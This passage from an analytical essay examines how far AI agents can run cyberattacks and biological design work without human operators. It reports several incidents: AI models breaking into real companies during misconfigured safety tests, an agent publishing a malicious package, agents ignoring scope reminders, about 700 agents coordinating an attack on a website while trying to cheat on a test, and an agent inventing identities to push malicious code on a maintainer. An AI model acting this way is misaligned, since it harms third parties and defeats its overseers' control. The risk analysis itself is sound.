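The trial's lead author described a similar change in July 2026, in Hex-Rays' *LLMs Have Reshaped How We Think About Decompilation and Collaboration*. At the qualifying round of a major hacking contest, nobody else on the author's team had opened the usual reverse-engineering software. Everyone was running coding agents, which used it for them. The people suggested approaches, rejected attacks that didn't work and repaired the agents' tools, and some agents still struggled with the harder tasks. This is one team's experience, published by a company that sells reverse-engineering software, but people did much the same jobs in Yu and colleagues' network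 trial, where the model failed to get into the network in its one run without a person.

A weaker model may need only very simple help. Gemma 4 31B, which runs on a single graphics processor, averaged 3.2 on the server program when it had to navigate the code on its own and 6.8 when the researchers put the whole translated program into its prompt. An operator could do that with standard software and no understanding of the code, but so could a better harness, so this kind of help is easy to automate. The same change did not bring Gemma up to the top human standard on the file manager.

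### Break-ins that nobody directed

Reading code is only one part of an attack. The best evidence about whole break-ins without an operator comes from accidents during safety tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions told each model to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's machine, in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. The cases involved seven runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours each, and no person directed the models while they worked.

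In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the break-ins it covers to basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords.

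Claude Mythos 5 had more trouble. It reached the internet after about 30 actions, and by the 70th it planned to publish a malicious software package that the target might install. It needed an account on a public website to do that, and an email address to open the account. It looked for a phone number to register the email address, but couldn't get the money to pay for one. It eventually found another way to register, and published the package around the 1,400th of its 1,881 actions. It had spent about 70% of the run on a registration problem that a person with a phone could probably have solved in minutes.

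The models planned these intrusions, chose real targets and kept going for many hours without an operator, but they were much worse at recognising that the systems were real. In its reasoning during the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised only about 1% of the results it received as signs of a real system. When Anthropic showed the same results one at a time to fresh copies of the model, they classed 79% as real. A second opinion would have helped, and another copy of the model could have given it instead of a person.

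A person's instructions may also lose their effect quickly. Anthropic replayed parts of the run and inserted a reminder to stay within the exercise. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three turns since the reminder. An operator who wants to control a long attack may have to keep repeating the limits.

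These cases provide little evidence about sustained operations. A spy may need to stay hidden in a network for months, and an extortionist has to negotiate and collect a payment, but Claude did neither. In each run, one copy of the model worked on one exercise and didn't try to hide what it had done. Anthropic also found the runs by searching a vast number of tests for break-ins, so the runs can't be used to estimate how often a model would succeed.

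A larger accident came closer to a sustained campaign. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while trying to learn how to cheat on a test. Most of the activity took place between 8 and 13 July 2026. The agents shared methods on an improvised message board, where one of them often assigned work to others, and OpenAI didn't realise for about a week that its agents were responsible. So agents can coordinate for several days without human direction. But OpenAI had provided the computers and, for some runs, far more computing effort than its customers can buy. A criminal would have to pay for those resources or steal them.

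Agents have also tried to manipulate people, with less success. During tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in late July, an agent invented several identities to try to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The maintainer refused, though someone they already knew might have persuaded them. AISI warns that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse result, so a more capable agent might succeed.

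### Biological design tools

In biology, coding agents are taking over the running of specialised software. Some of this software consists of AI models that learn from biological data instead of ordinary text, such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes. Researchers used to treat these tools and chatbots as separate risks. Chatbots might give beginners knowledge they lacked, while the tools might let experts design something more dangerous than before. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents have blurred this division because they can operate the specialised tools for a user.

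In 2023, GPT-4 could give someone step-by-step instructions for protein design software, but the person still had to follow them. Agents can now do some of this work themselves. In one project that Righetti and colleagues cite, agents built a process that designed working nanobodies, small proteins related to antibodies.

Beginners benefit because they no longer need to know how to run the software, while experts can generate and test many more designs. The specialist gained nothing in the invented four-stage example because the example is limited to whether people can complete a fixed project. In practice, a specialist might use an agent to attempt a more ambitious one.

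There is still little evidence that beginners can do this. Righetti and colleagues tested a coding agent with one user who had no background in biology but was an experienced AI engineer. They acknowledge that people who know neither subject may still struggle.

They also suspect that a shortage of good data will slow the development of new tools, however fast agents can write code. They estimate that AlphaFold 2 cost about $1 million to train in 2021. The public collection of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took scientists decades to build.

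### Replacing the operator's hands

A person or a machine still has to turn a computer design into a physical sample. Righetti and colleagues treat automated laboratory work mainly as a future possibility. The demonstrations described earlier support their caution, since specialists built or ran all of them. Companies are working on the problem, and Anthropic, for example, has offered some laboratories and manufacturers an early version of a standard for agents that operate physical devices.

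Hiring a laboratory is a more immediate option. In the invented example, a novice with a model has a 10% chance of succeeding at execution and about a 1% chance overall. If a hired laboratory has a 70% chance at execution, the novice's overall chance rises to 7.6%, provided the laboratory accepts the order. Hiring gives the novice a better chance than working alone if laboratories accept more than one order in seven (10% divided by 70%). This comparison ignores the risk that the laboratory calls the police.

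Unlike the seller of an exploit kit, a legitimate laboratory would not knowingly help with a crime, so a novice would have to deceive a laboratory or find a dishonest one. Righetti and colleagues want governments to require screening of DNA orders and to oversee laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, because a coding agent is less useful for getting past these checks than for getting past software safeguards.

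An operator who used automation or hired labour might no longer need manual skill, but would still need money, a credible identity and a plausible reason for placing an order.

### What stays human longest

Agents already need less human help to gain access online, where they can find passwords or register accounts themselves. Mythos 5 eventually got its account without help, but it got no money, and the agent in the UK tests did not gain a stranger's trust. Getting money and trust will probably remain difficult for longer than registering an account. However, all of these agents were doing test exercises, and none had an accomplice who could lend them a bank account.

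The need for human intent should last longer, because a model that can do everything else still needs a goal. The accidents complicate this, because Claude attacked real companies when people had only given it an attacking task for a harmless purpose. But a criminal's particular aim, such as extorting money from one hospital, still has to come from the criminal.

Members of a group also have to answer to each other. The people in GTG-1002, the espionage group that used Claude, approved each major step of an attack, and most of the penetration testers in Yu and colleagues' survey would keep a person involved even if a model could do the whole job. Groups want someone who knows which risks they can accept and whom they can hold responsible for mistakes. This need comes from how people organise themselves, so better models may not reduce it. A lone attacker has nobody to answer to and can delegate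 as much of the work as the model will do.

Whether a human needs to act physically depends on the task. A network intrusion may require no physical action, while laboratory work will need human hands until machines can do it reliably and an attacker can get access to those machines.

### When the model is the stronger partner

The table uses the four-stage example to show how the operator's skill matters less as the model improves. Each stage still goes to whichever partner is better at it.

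| What the model does well (0.9 chance of success) | Novice with model | Skilled operator with model | Skilled operator's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical knowledge only | 1.1% | 35% | 33 times |
| Everything except execution | 7.3% | 51% | 7 times |
| All four stages | 66% | 66% | None |

When the model supplies only knowledge, the operator must be capable. Once the model can also plan and adapt, a skilled operator's only advantage over a novice is manual skill. If the model can do all four stages, the operator's skill no longer affects the result, and the danger depends on how many people have both the intent and the access to start an attack. Models are already close to this point in analysing small programs, but not in laboratory work.

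An operator can also make a strong model perform worse. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people tend to lower the performance of an AI that is better than they are, and in freestyle chess the advantage of adding a human to an engine almost disappeared as the engines improved. An attacker with a model more capable than they are would do better to set the goal, provide the access and leave the rest to the model.

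The original claim was that a person and a model can succeed together where each would fail alone. For hacking, the claim is becoming that a person with little skill can start an attack that the model then carries out. An autonomous run would then show fairly well what such a person could achieve, as long as the evaluators gave the model the accounts, money and equipment a real operator would provide. In biology, an autonomous run on a computer would still leave out the laboratory work, where Active Site's beginners most often failed even when they had a sound plan.
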